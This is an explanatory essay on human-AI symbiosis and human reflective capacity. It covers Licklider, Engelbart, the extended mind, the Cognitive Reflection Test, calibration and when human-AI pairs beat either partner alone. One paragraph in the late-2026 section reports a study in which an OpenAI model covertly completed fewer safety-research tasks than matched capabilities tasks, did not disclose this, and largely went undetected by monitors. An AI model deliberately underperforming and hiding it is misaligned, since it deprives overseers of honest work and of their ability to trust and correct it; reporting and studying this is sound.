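# Human-AI symbiosis and the cultivation of human reflection

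## What human-AI symbiosis means

Human-AI symbiosis is a close working partnership in which a person and an AI system each contribute something to the thinking that the other does not. Its advocates want AI to extend human deliberation without taking it over. The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider described the idea as early as 1960, when computer users took their problems to a programmer and might wait a week for an answer.

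Augmentation means using a machine to raise what a person can do while the person still does part of the thinking. Symbiosis is a demanding kind of augmentation, because the machine must contribute to the thinking as well. Automation means having a machine do a task in place of a person. A lawyer can use the same chatbot in all three ways: to argue a case through (symbiosis), to search old judgments faster (augmentation) or to write a draft that is sent out unread (automation). Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary. *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface*, a review of the competing terms, traces much of the disagreement to where each school locates agency. Cyberneticists treat the machine as an extension of the body, researchers on distributed cognition locate agency in the whole system of people and tools, and researchers on "hybrid intelligence" adjust agency task by task.

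The AI in human-AI symbiosis is mostly the large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes the GPT type as a network that calculates how likely words are in a particular context. Trott's *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"* points out that the products people use have had further training, they often have access to a search engine or other software, and some carry out many actions without a user's input. An AI agent is a language model set up to work in this last way, choosing and carrying out the steps toward a goal someone gives it.

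### Licklider's partnership

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) opens with the fig tree. Only one species of insect pollinates it, and the insect's larva lives and feeds inside the tree's ovary, so the tree depends on the insect to reproduce and the insect depends on the tree for food. Licklider wanted a comparably close partnership between two unlike parties, a human and a computer, and contrasted it with two existing arrangements. In "mechanically extended man", a phrase from the engineer J. D. North, the operator supplies all the initiative and direction while the machine extends the operator's arm or eye, so there is only one organism and no partnership. The other arrangement was the semi-automatic system, which engineers had meant to automate fully but could not. Its operators do whatever work is left over, and are "there more to help than to be helped".

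In Licklider's comparison, the wasp starves without the fig tree, a dependence that nobody should want between people and machines. A person who could not think without a machine would fit the biological definition of symbiosis, but would have lost the deliberation that the machine was meant to extend. Licklider did not address this problem; his concern in 1960 was that people and computers were not coupled closely enough.

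Computers of that time solved problems that someone had already formulated, and Licklider thought formulating the problem was often the hard part. He wanted a machine that could help with this quickly enough to expose flaws in the reasoning while the person was still working out the question. He therefore proposed a division of labour in which people would set the goals, formulate hypotheses, ask questions, think of mechanisms and models, define the criteria and judge what the machine produced. They would also handle very improbable situations and fill gaps where the machine had no routine. The machine would turn hypotheses into testable models, run them against data, simulate, calculate and plot. It might also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, in a "clearly secondary status". But Licklider expected the contributions to blend so closely in many operations that an analyst could hardly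 separate them.

Licklider's case for symbiosis rested partly on self-observation. He had found no time-and-motion study of scientific work, so he kept a record of his own in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs, and teaching an assistant how to plot them. He once had to compare six experimental results on how background noise affects the intelligibility of speech, and no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours making the figures comparable, after which he could read off the answer in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that his choice of what to attempt had depended more on whether the clerical work was feasible than on whether he was intellectually capable of it.

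Licklider was the only subject of his study and recorded his own time. He knew the sample was inadequate, and he hoped that he was not typical but feared that he was. The figure therefore supports little beyond the claim that one researcher spent most of his working hours on chores that a machine could do. Licklider also assumed that these chores were not thinking. Spending an afternoon reconciling six definitions of noise may help someone understand noise better, and he did not measure that benefit.

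Licklider did not expect the arrangement to last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, and he noted that a program by Herbert Gelernter already proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, with similar errors. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". His argument favours the partnership only while the pair does better than the machine alone, and whether it still does is an empirical question. It gives no reason to keep people thinking after that point, so symbiosis as a lasting goal needs a different argument.

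### Engelbart's trained human

Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart took up the human side of the partnership. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined his aim as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as that person needs, and find solutions. The definition lists comprehension separately from solutions. Engelbart gives the example of an architect working at a three-foot-wide screen with a computer "clerk". The architect sketches an excavation into a hillside, and the clerk draws it and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Meanwhile, the architect keeps lists of specifications and considerations, which grow into a linked record of the thinking behind the design.

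Engelbart's framework behind this example has four parts, which he called augmentation means: artifacts (the tools), language (the concepts and symbols a person thinks with), methodology (the procedures for approaching a problem) and training in the other three. He insisted on treating the person and these means as one system, because a change in one part makes further changes worthwhile in others. He imagined a typewriter with a stylus that copies passages from old drafts. At first it only saves retyping. Then the writer finds it practical to write down ideas in any order and rearrange them later, and after that to keep more elaborate files and adopt methods that used to take too much labour.

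Engelbart also tested the idea in reverse, making a writing tool worse by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower and less precise, hurrying made the letters bigger, and the arm tired. He inferred that a civilisation with nothing better to write with would have kept different records and worked out fewer long arguments. The experiment only shows the effect on handwriting, and his inference about civilisation is a plausible conjecture.

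Engelbart accepted the label "intelligence amplification" for his project, but he attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole system and held that the person's native intelligence stays the same. Assisted performance, or how well someone does with the tools at hand, must therefore be distinguished from unaided performance, or how well they do without them. On Engelbart's account, a new AI model changes one of the four means, the artifacts, and its value to the user depends on whether methods and training change with it.

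### Would an AI pass the notebook test?

Engelbart placed intelligence in the system of person and tools. In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) went further and placed part of the mind there. They start from the computer game Tetris, whose players fit falling shapes into slots. Players can turn a shape with an on-screen button in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, or in their imagination in about 1,000. They use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. If an implant did the same job inside the skull, people would readily call it thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason why the skull should make the difference. They count a part of the world as part of the cognitive process when it does something we would call cognitive if it happened in the head.

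Beliefs need a longer argument, which Clark and Chalmers make with an example of two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he carries everywhere and walks there too. Inga believed the address before she recalled it. They argue that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. They reject the objection that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, because this adds a step that explains nothing more in his case than in Inga's, and nobody says that she believed her memory held the address and then consulted it.

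Other critics doubt that ink on paper can be part of a mind. Adams and Aizawa, for example, argued that written marks have meaning only by convention, whereas brain states have it intrinsically. Clark replied in *Memento's Revenge* that people also think with conventional symbols, as when they picture a Venn diagram.

Four features make Otto's notebook count as part of his mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily access its contents, he automatically endorses what he finds there, and he wrote it down because he had consciously endorsed it. A language model on a phone can meet the first two conditions. It does badly on past endorsement, because an AI that forms its own answers produces sentences that its user has never seen and so cannot have endorsed. But Clark and Chalmers thought that condition was debatable, so an AI that fails it may still count as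 part of its user's mind.

The condition of automatic endorsement is harder to meet. In his later restatement, Clark says that people should not usually scrutinize the retrieved information critically, as they do other people's opinions, and that Google on a mobile phone fails for this reason. A language model's output resembles an opinion more than a notebook entry. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that because people should not automatically endorse what a model produces, a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". A user who accepts every answer unread comes closer to meeting the condition, so the people whose minds an AI extends most fully, in Clark and Chalmers's 1998 sense, would be those who check it least. Clark and Chalmers were describing when something works as a person's belief, so passing their test does not show that the person is thinking well.

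This verdict applies only to beliefs. The Tetris button did not have to meet an endorsement condition to count as part of the player's thinking, and an AI might likewise be part of a user's thinking even if its conclusions are not yet the user's own. But a Tetris player can see at once whether the rotated shape fits, while a model can reach a conclusion through reasoning that its user has not followed and perhaps could not follow.

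Some philosophers have therefore looked for a category between tool and mind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers the "AI extenders" of Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), a category that drops the requirement of automatic endorsement. Extenders carry their own risks: the extended ability may atrophy, the user may become dependent, and someone may manipulate the user through the extender. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coin "midtended" for work that falls between what a person intends from within and what an outside resource extends. Clark remains more welcoming. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he calls it our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems, though he also wants precautions. *Doom Researching* (2026) credits him with the term "extended cognitive hygiene" for the critical practices that keep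 delegated thinking from degrading the thinker.

### AI as part of the self

A bold recent version of the idea treats AI as part of its user. *Position* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026), whose slogan is "AI as Part of Self", starts from the observation that AI now shapes what people attend to, how they frame choices and what they come to believe. It concludes that external constraints alone cannot make AI safe, and that designers should work on the human-AI pair as a whole through "cognitive co-regulation", in which each side constrains and adjusts the other.

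They call the pair's way of working "symbiotic cognition". It differs from distributed cognition, which belongs to a group such as a cockpit crew with its instruments, and from extended cognition, in which an artifact extends one person's mind. In symbiotic cognition, people keep goal-setting, normative judgement, the interpretation of context and decisions that depend on values. AI contributes large-scale pattern recognition, probabilistic inference, the rapid integration of information and the exploration of alternatives. Licklider gave machines a secondary role in pattern-matching and included forming hypotheses among the human tasks. The newer list puts pattern recognition first among AI's contributions and leaves hypotheses out of the human tasks.

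Gutoreva and colleagues object to unstructured delegation, where an AI takes over evaluation and nobody redesigns the human role to match. They accept offloading mental work in itself, since people have long relied on writing and numerals. They ask for systems that justify their answers, signal uncertainty, show where claims come from, let users compare sources and prompt them to verify when the stakes are high. They also draw on a proposal called System 0, which holds that AI filters the options before a person starts to deliberate, as a recommendation feed does. If so, a warning label on the final answer comes too late to affect which options the person considers. They acknowledge that System 0 still lacks direct empirical validation.

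Gutoreva and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that AI has no intentions and so cannot coordinate with anyone. They reply that only its functional effects on the human matter. The second is that true coordination needs symmetry. They reply that experts and novices coordinate well without it. The third is that older work on supervising automation, with its advice on levels of automation and calibrated trust, already covers the subject. They reply that agents working through long tasks break the supervisory relationship before the human can recover it.

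That last reply is hard to reconcile with their list of limitations, where they grant that claims made with conversational models in mind may not apply to agents working over long periods. An agent that runs overnight isn't part of anyone's thinking while it works, so constraining it from outside seems the obvious approach. The measures they suggest are also unfinished. One is the mutual information between a person's decisions and the AI's, which is how much either series reveals about the other. Someone who copies every answer would score very high on it. Their other index, how far people's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions, would catch the copyist but cannot distinguish good independent judgement from stubbornness. They also acknowledge that nobody has directly validated the framework. The narrower point that a safe model can still leave its user reasoning badly holds up and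 is useful.

### Licklider's list in late 2026

Licklider observed that people instruct computers by specifying courses of action and instruct each other by specifying goals. People can now largely instruct AI agents by specifying goals too, so much of his division of labour no longer holds. Machines took over the clerical work, as he foresaw, but on a scale that "clerical" barely describes. Jarred Sumner, in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. Licklider also left it to people to recall that somebody did relevant work in 1947, which a model with a search engine now does well.

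Humans are no longer the only ones who form hypotheses and think of mechanisms. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about what computing tasks are hard even to approximate. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged that the proof contains a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November, as did an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a claim about short paths along the edges of many-sided shapes. Sophie Huiberts covered the disproof in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026).

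Asking the questions has held up better as a human role, at least in these cases. People had posed all three problems long before, so the machines were solving problems already formulated, as Licklider said the computers of 1960 were meant to do. This slightly overstates the human role, since whoever writes a long proof must pose many smaller questions along the way.

Machines can now do some of the evaluation, but not all of it. In mathematics, Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, verified the Hirsch disproof. In physics, a model has occasionally even corrected the humans. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations and found 49 of its final answers correct. Several had first been marked wrong, but the model had found errors in the human solutions. Most questions of policy or value have no proof checker or reference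 answer, so humans still have to define the criteria for judging them.

People still fill gaps, though not the rare emergencies Licklider had in mind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested models on questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of them correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86 per cent when the models had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants.

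Licklider assigned goals and motivation to people, "at least in the early years". People still set the goals, but the machine is less certain to work fully towards them than a computer that either ran its program or stopped. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16 per cent of graded items when the work was presented as AI capabilities research, and about 10 per cent on matched tasks presented as safety research. The model did not disclose the difference, and OpenAI's monitors mostly did not detect it.

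## What reflective capacity is and how it is tested

Reflective capacity is the ability and disposition to examine one's own beliefs, reasons and aims, and to revise them for good reasons. People draw on it when they set goals and judge results, two jobs that Licklider gave them. It needs an explicit definition because designers use the word "reflection" loosely. *Reflective Computing* (Akhtar, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that work on interactive systems often invokes reflection without defining or evaluating it. Philosophers and psychologists have been more precise, though each has described only part of the capacity.

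### Examining beliefs

In *How We Think* (1910), the philosopher John Dewey defined reflective thought as "active, persistent, and careful consideration" of a belief in light of its grounds and the conclusions it leads to. He thought it began with a difficulty, as when a traveller comes to an unfamiliar fork in the road. The traveller can pick a road and trust to luck, or climb a tree and look for evidence.

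Dewey divided reflection into five steps. One of his examples is a student who wondered about a pole on the upper deck of a ferry. The student first felt a difficulty, because the pole looked like a flagpole but stuck out almost horizontally. The second step was to define the difficulty. The pole had no cord or pulley, and the boat sometimes flew flags from two other staffs. Third, the student thought of other explanations. The pole might be an ornament, a wireless terminal or a pointer to show the pilot which way the boat was heading. Fourth, the student reasoned out what a suggestion implied. A wireless terminal would belong at the highest point of the boat, and tugboats would hardly need one, yet they carried the same poles. The fifth step was to look for evidence that would confirm or refute a suggestion. The student saw that the pole sat below the pilot house and tilted upward so that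 the pilot could see its tip projecting ahead, which supported the idea that it was a pointer.

A person who accepts the first suggestion skips most of these steps. Dewey thought this tempting because suspending judgement is "somewhat painful", and he wanted education to train people to stay in doubt and look for rival suggestions. But he thought it as foolish to take too much care over one question as too little over another. He also held that a belief reached by inquiry differs in kind from one absorbed by habit, even if the inquiry ends in error. A person can therefore reflect well and still be wrong, which makes reflection awkward to measure with questions that have right answers.

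### Examining principles and wants

Many questions can't be settled by observation. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1971) describes how someone might reason about one of them, what is just. People are confident of some judgements, for example that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, but much less sure how a society should distribute wealth. Rawls looked for principles that would fit the judgements people are confident of and guide them on the doubtful ones. He derived these principles from an imagined choice made by people who do not know their own place in society. Where the principles clashed with a judgement, he could change either his description of that choice or the judgement itself. He called the state in which principles and judgements match "reflective equilibrium". It may not last, because a new case or argument can upset it, and even the judgements people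 are confident of remain open to revision.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* treats this back-and-forth as standard practice in moral and political philosophy. However, a bigot could use it to make bigoted judgements perfectly consistent. Rawls partly guards against this by starting from judgements that people have examined carefully and believe to be impartial. But they may be mistaken about their own impartiality, so consistency alone cannot show that someone has revised a view for good reasons.

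Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes several kinds of desire, which lecture notes from Pomona College define as follows. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves the person to act. Frankfurt's example of a second-order desire without the matching volition is a doctor who wants to feel a patient's craving for a drug in order to understand it, but does not want the craving to lead to taking the drug. An unwilling addict craves the drug but does not want to act on the craving. Frankfurt contrasts this addict with a "wanton", who has desires but no preference about which of them to act on.

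A wanton can be rational, and may reason brilliantly about how to get the drug. Frankfurt's main contribution to the definition is to separate skill in pursuing aims from the examination of those aims. A person with an excellent adviser on how to achieve their aims could still be a wanton if they never examined the aims themselves.

One difficulty for his account, raised as a question for students in notes from Pomona College, is why it should stop at the second order rather than go on to a third or fourth. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, challenges the special standing of second-order desires. He starts with Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she did not. Many people identify her true self with the wish. Knobe then reverses the case with a man who loves to paint but wishes he did not, having grown up among people who thought painting idle. The man may have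 examined this wish less than his love of painting. It seems best to let desires of each order be revised in light of the other, as Rawls does with principles and judgements. Reflection on aims can then stop, at any order, when a person's wants no longer conflict and no further doubt arises.

### Processing power and the disposition to use it

Psychologists have asked what starts a person reflecting at all. Many of them work with dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick, effortless thinking from slower, deliberate thinking. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, illustrates it with two tasks. Recognising your maths teacher's face takes no effort, whereas finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places without a calculator takes a learned method and some motivation. The popular names for the two are System 1 and System 2. (Shaw and Nave, two researchers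 at the Wharton School, have proposed counting AI as an external "System 3".)

Critics object that the features usually attributed to Type 1 and Type 2 processing do not reliably go together, since a quick answer may be right and a slow one biased. *Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing* replies that most of these features are not essential. On this view, Type 1 processing is autonomous, meaning that it runs without direction. Type 2 processing lets a thinker keep a supposition separate from their beliefs, which hypothetical thinking requires. Evans and Stanovich (2013) concede that some criticisms are right about some versions of the theory. In the version they prefer, autonomous processes supply a default answer, which stands unless reasoning intervenes. The definition of reflective capacity depends only on this modest claim.

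*Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, by the psychologist Keith Stanovich, divides deliberate thinking into two parts. The algorithmic mind provides the processing power to keep a supposition separate and work through it. The reflective mind detects that the default answer needs interrupting and starts that work. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) summarises the reflective mind as a person's thinking dispositions, values about knowledge and awareness of their own thinking. Two people with equal processing power can therefore reason very differently if one of them rarely stops to use it. A language model can give anyone a great deal of processing power, but the user must still suspect that a question needs more thought, unless the model's output prompts that suspicion first.

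### One decision, in six parts

Together, these accounts describe six parts of reflective capacity that a person can train or lose: noticing that there is a question, producing alternatives, weighing reasons, calibrating confidence, persisting, and revising one's aims. For example, suppose Ruth, a physiotherapist in Leeds with a capable AI on her phone, has until Friday to accept a better-paid job in Bristol.

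Ruth has spent two days asking whether she can afford to move from Leeds to Bristol. On the third, she notices that she has not asked whether she wants to leave. An AI could have asked her that on the first day, as a friend might have. She would not have had to notice the question herself, but she would still have had to take it seriously.

Producing alternatives is the easiest part to hand over. Ruth sees two options, and the AI adds a later start date, a six-month trial and a raise in Leeds. Dewey observed that suggestions simply occur to people, or fail to, depending largely on their past experience. So it matters little whether an idea came from Ruth or the AI, provided that she tests it. But if she never looks beyond the AI's list, the list limits what she can choose.

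The AI can also do much of the work of weighing reasons. It can compare rents and take-home pay, explain the pension rules and make the best case for each city. Suppose it then tells Ruth that, judging from three years of her messages, living near her father should count for more than the salary. She might think of specific Sundays with him and agree. That is still her reflection, just as it would be if her brother had made the argument. But if she accepts this without knowing why it is right, she has learned a prediction about herself without weighing the reasons.

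Ruth is 90 per cent sure that she would make friends in Bristol within a year. The AI can tell her how people who move at her age usually fare and remind her of earlier predictions that went wrong. If she lowers her confidence to 60 per cent because of this evidence, she has calibrated it herself. If she merely repeats a figure from the AI, the figure may be good, but she is no better at judging how much she knows.

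The AI can help her persist by keeping notes and bringing the question back on Thursday evening. It can also end her discomfort in four seconds with a recommendation. Whether she keeps thinking after reading it is up to her. For a minor choice, such as one between two removal firms, she might reasonably stop there.

Ruth realises that she wants a job in Bristol largely because her sister has just been promoted, and she wishes that didn't influence her. She has also always told herself that her career should come first until she is forty, yet she is sure that leaving her father this year would be wrong. She can give up the rule, qualify it or reconsider her judgement about leaving. An AI could point out the conflict and ask useful questions. If it settled the conflict and Ruth simply adopted the result, her aims would change without her having revised them herself.

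In each part, Ruth can take material such as questions, options, calculations and arguments from the machine, but the reflection stops being hers if she also lets the machine accept or reject that material for her. She can still choose to defer on particular matters. It is sensible to let an accountant or an AI settle the tax question if she has grounds for trusting the answer, though where to defer is also something to reflect on.

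### The Cognitive Reflection Test

The best-known test of reflection, by Frederick, has three questions. In the first, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the respondent must work out the price of the ball. Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05, or 5 cents.

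The other two problems work the same way. If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, 100 machines make 100 widgets in 5 minutes, but the answer that comes to mind is 100 minutes. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, it covers half the lake on day 47, but many people say day 24.

Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, mostly university students, in 35 studies. A third got every question wrong and 17 per cent got all three right. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had the highest average, only 48 per cent had a perfect score. He had good evidence that the wrong answer usually comes first. People who answered correctly had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out in favour of 5, and nobody had done the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 per cent of people would solve the problem, while those who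 answered 5 cents guessed 62 per cent. Respondents also did much better on a problem with the same structure but a less tempting answer, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more. (The bagel costs 12.)

Researchers disagree about what a low score means. In his abstract, Frederick calls the quality he measured an "ability or disposition", which includes both sides of Stanovich's distinction between processing power and the readiness to use it. *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* emphasizes disposition. It argues that the test captures miserly thinking, the habit of using as little mental effort as possible, which intelligence tests do not assess in the same way. But the questions also require arithmetic, so someone may pause, doubt the first answer and still fail to find the right one.

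In 2023, Meyer and Frederick returned to the bat-and-ball problem with 59 studies and more than 73,000 participants, a project that the philosopher Nick Byrd discusses in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*. They found that people often kept the wrong intuition even when the studies got them to reflect further. A wrong answer therefore does not always mean that the person never stopped to think. Some people also answer correctly without reflecting, because the problem is now famous and they remember the solution.

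The test also covers only some of the six parts. The question is already written down, so the solver doesn't have to notice it. The solver must doubt an answer, check it and persist for perhaps a minute, but doesn't have to examine any aims. Frederick compared the scores with people's choices between sooner and later rewards. Offered $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month, 60 per cent of those with perfect scores chose to wait, against 35 per cent of those who scored zero. Waiting earns more interest than any bank pays, so a little reflection favours it. But when the choice was between a 30-minute massage in two weeks and a 45-minute one later, the two groups were almost the same, with 27 and 28 per cent choosing to wait. Low scorers were more impatient for a book, however. The lowest scorers would pay $4.54 on average to get it overnight instead of in two weeks, while the highest scorers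 would pay $2.18. None of these choices shows whether people had asked themselves what was worth wanting.

### Other measures, and what they leave out

The need-for-cognition scale, which Cacioppo and Petty introduced in 1982, measures disposition more directly. Respondents rate how well statements about enjoying hard thinking describe them. Shaw and Nave describe the trait as a stable tendency to engage in effortful thought and enjoy it. This trait is close to the persistence Dewey wanted, and a person with little of it will probably reflect less. But enjoying thought does not make someone good at it. A person who enjoys constructing arguments for what they already believe would also score well on the scale.

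Calibration scores compare confidence with accuracy. Suppose someone answers 100 questions and says how sure they are of each answer. They are 90 per cent sure on 50 questions and get 35 right, which is 70 per cent. They are 60 per cent sure on the other 50 and get 30 right, which matches their confidence. Their average confidence is 75 per cent and their accuracy is 65 per cent, so they are overconfident by 10 points. A more detailed score squares the gap at each level of confidence and averages the squares across questions: (50 × 0.2² + 50 × 0²) / 100 = 0.02, where zero means perfect calibration.

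Someone can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which of their answers are wrong, for example by being right 65 per cent of the time and reporting 65 per cent confidence in every answer. Researchers therefore also need to check whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Both checks require knowing which answers are right, so researchers could eventually score Ruth's forecast about making friends, but not her judgement that she ought to stay near her father.

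In self-report surveys, researchers ask people how carefully they think, or whether an AI has changed how much they think. Surveys are cheap and can cover months of ordinary work, which a laboratory can't reproduce. But they depend on people observing their own thinking accurately, which is one of the abilities in question. Frederick asked some of his respondents to compare themselves with the average person taking the same survey. The lowest and highest scorers on his test both said they procrastinated more than average, by about one point on an 11-point scale. This suggests that some respondents misjudged themselves, because a whole sample can't procrastinate more than its own average.

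The largest gap in these tests is reflection on aims. In the bat-and-ball problem the aim is given, measuring calibration requires questions with known answers, and a person can enjoy hard thinking without ever asking whether their ambitions are worth having. Researchers could grade what people say or write about their choices. Akhtar describes one scale for this, by Fleck and Fitzpatrick, which runs from plain description up to critical reflection. Akhtar also examined 134 interactive systems and judged that only 12 helped people reflect beyond description, though he chose the 134 as notable examples rather than at random. Because a language model can now write a thoughtful-sounding account of anyone's values, researchers would have to collect these accounts without AI, and perhaps ask months later whether people had acted on them.

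### Three yardsticks

Most experiments on AI and reasoning measure something narrower than reflective capacity. They measure assisted performance, unaided performance, or selective reliance, which means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Engelbart's account separates the first two, and researchers often measure unaided performance after a person has used AI for a while. One way to score selective reliance is to subtract the share of wrong advice a person accepts from the share of right advice they accept. Someone who accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero.

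The three can move in different directions. Imagine Daniel, who decides whether an insurer should pay claims. In January he starts working with an AI, and by December his employer has replaced it with a better one. Each month he decides 100 claims with the AI and 100 equally difficult ones without it.

| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Claims on which the AI's advice is right | 80 | 95 |
| Right advice that Daniel accepts | 68 of 80 (85%) | 95 of 95 (100%) |
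| Wrong advice that Daniel accepts | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Assisted performance (correct decisions) | 80 | 96 |
| Unaided performance (correct decisions) | 70 | 60 |
| Selective reliance (difference in acceptance) | 45 points | 20 points |

Daniel's own judgement has declined. Without the AI he now makes 40 errors where he used to make 30, and he accepts wrong advice twice as readily. His employer might miss this and conclude that he has become a better assessor, because his errors with the AI have fallen from 20 to 4, but that improvement came from the new AI. The new AI also makes the decline harder to detect, because in December it gave wrong advice on only five claims, too few to show reliably whether Daniel can still recognise a mistake. A researcher would need many more claims or would have to plant some errors deliberately.

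## When a person and an AI together do better than either alone

The oldest argument for symbiosis is that a person and an AI do the best work together. Licklider made it in 1960 and expected it to hold only temporarily. The weaker form of the claim is that a person does better with an AI than without one. This is usually true, but it would also be true if the person only copied a better machine. The stronger form, which researchers call complementarity, is that the pair also does better than the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as the pair making less error than either partner alone on a given task, with a given set of cases and way of working together. The same partners can therefore achieve it on one task and fail on another. An employer who cares only about results has a reason to keep a person involved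 only where the pair achieves it.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an AI answers a question and a person decides whether to keep the answer. The AI is right with probability *p*. The person replaces a share *a* of its right answers with wrong ones, and a share *b* of its wrong answers with right ones. The pair ends up right when the person leaves a right answer alone or repairs a wrong one:

P(pair is right) = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

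The AI alone is right with probability *p*. Subtracting that leaves (1 − *p*)*b* − *pa*, the repaired answers minus the spoiled ones, so the pair does better only if

*b* > *a* · *p*/(1 − *p*)

At 90 per cent accuracy, the AI gives nine right answers for every wrong one. The person therefore has nine times as many chances to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one, so *b* must be more than nine times *a* for the two together to do better than the AI alone.

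| AI's accuracy | *b* must exceed | Share of right answers a person can spoil and still break even, if they repair half the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 × *a* | 21% |
| 80% | 4 × *a* | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 × *a* | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 × *a* | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 × *a* | 0.5% |

In January, Daniel, the imaginary claims assessor, made no difference to the number of correct decisions. The AI was right on 80 claims in 100. He spoiled 15 per cent of its right answers and corrected 60 per cent of its wrong ones, which came to 12 claims each way. By December the AI was right on 95 claims in 100, and Daniel's own judgement had got worse. But he spoiled none of its right answers and corrected one in five of its wrong ones, so together they got one more claim in 100 right than the AI would have alone. When the AI is very accurate, leaving its right answers unchanged matters more than the assessor's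 own skill.

A better AI probably also lowers *b*, because its remaining mistakes are likely to be hard for people to see. People often miss the easier ones too. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, most participants who consulted an AI followed it when it was wrong. But a person can keep *a* close to zero by stepping in only on a kind of case that the AI is known to handle badly.

The rule treats all errors as equally bad and ignores the person's time. If repairing a wrong answer does *k* times as much good as spoiling a right one does harm, the threshold falls by a factor of *k*. With an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time and a *k* of 100, *b* need only be about as large as *a*. So a reviewer whose main job is to stop a rare disaster can be worth having even if they lower the average accuracy.

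### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), so the average pair did better than roughly three-quarters of unaided people. But the pairs did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

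Most of the systems studied were older kinds of AI, so the averages are out of date. The more lasting result is that the pair's performance depended on who was stronger to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

One set of experiments shows the contrast using the same design and an AI with the same accuracy, 73 per cent, on different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they must have changed at least 5 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. On bird photographs, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. By the formula above, they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to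 trust themselves.

The kind of task mattered as well. Pairs did worse by 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and better by 0.19 on creative tasks such as writing. The gain was based on only 34 results and could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The paper's explanation is that creative work mixes ideas with routine filling-in, so each partner can do a different part. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final choice.

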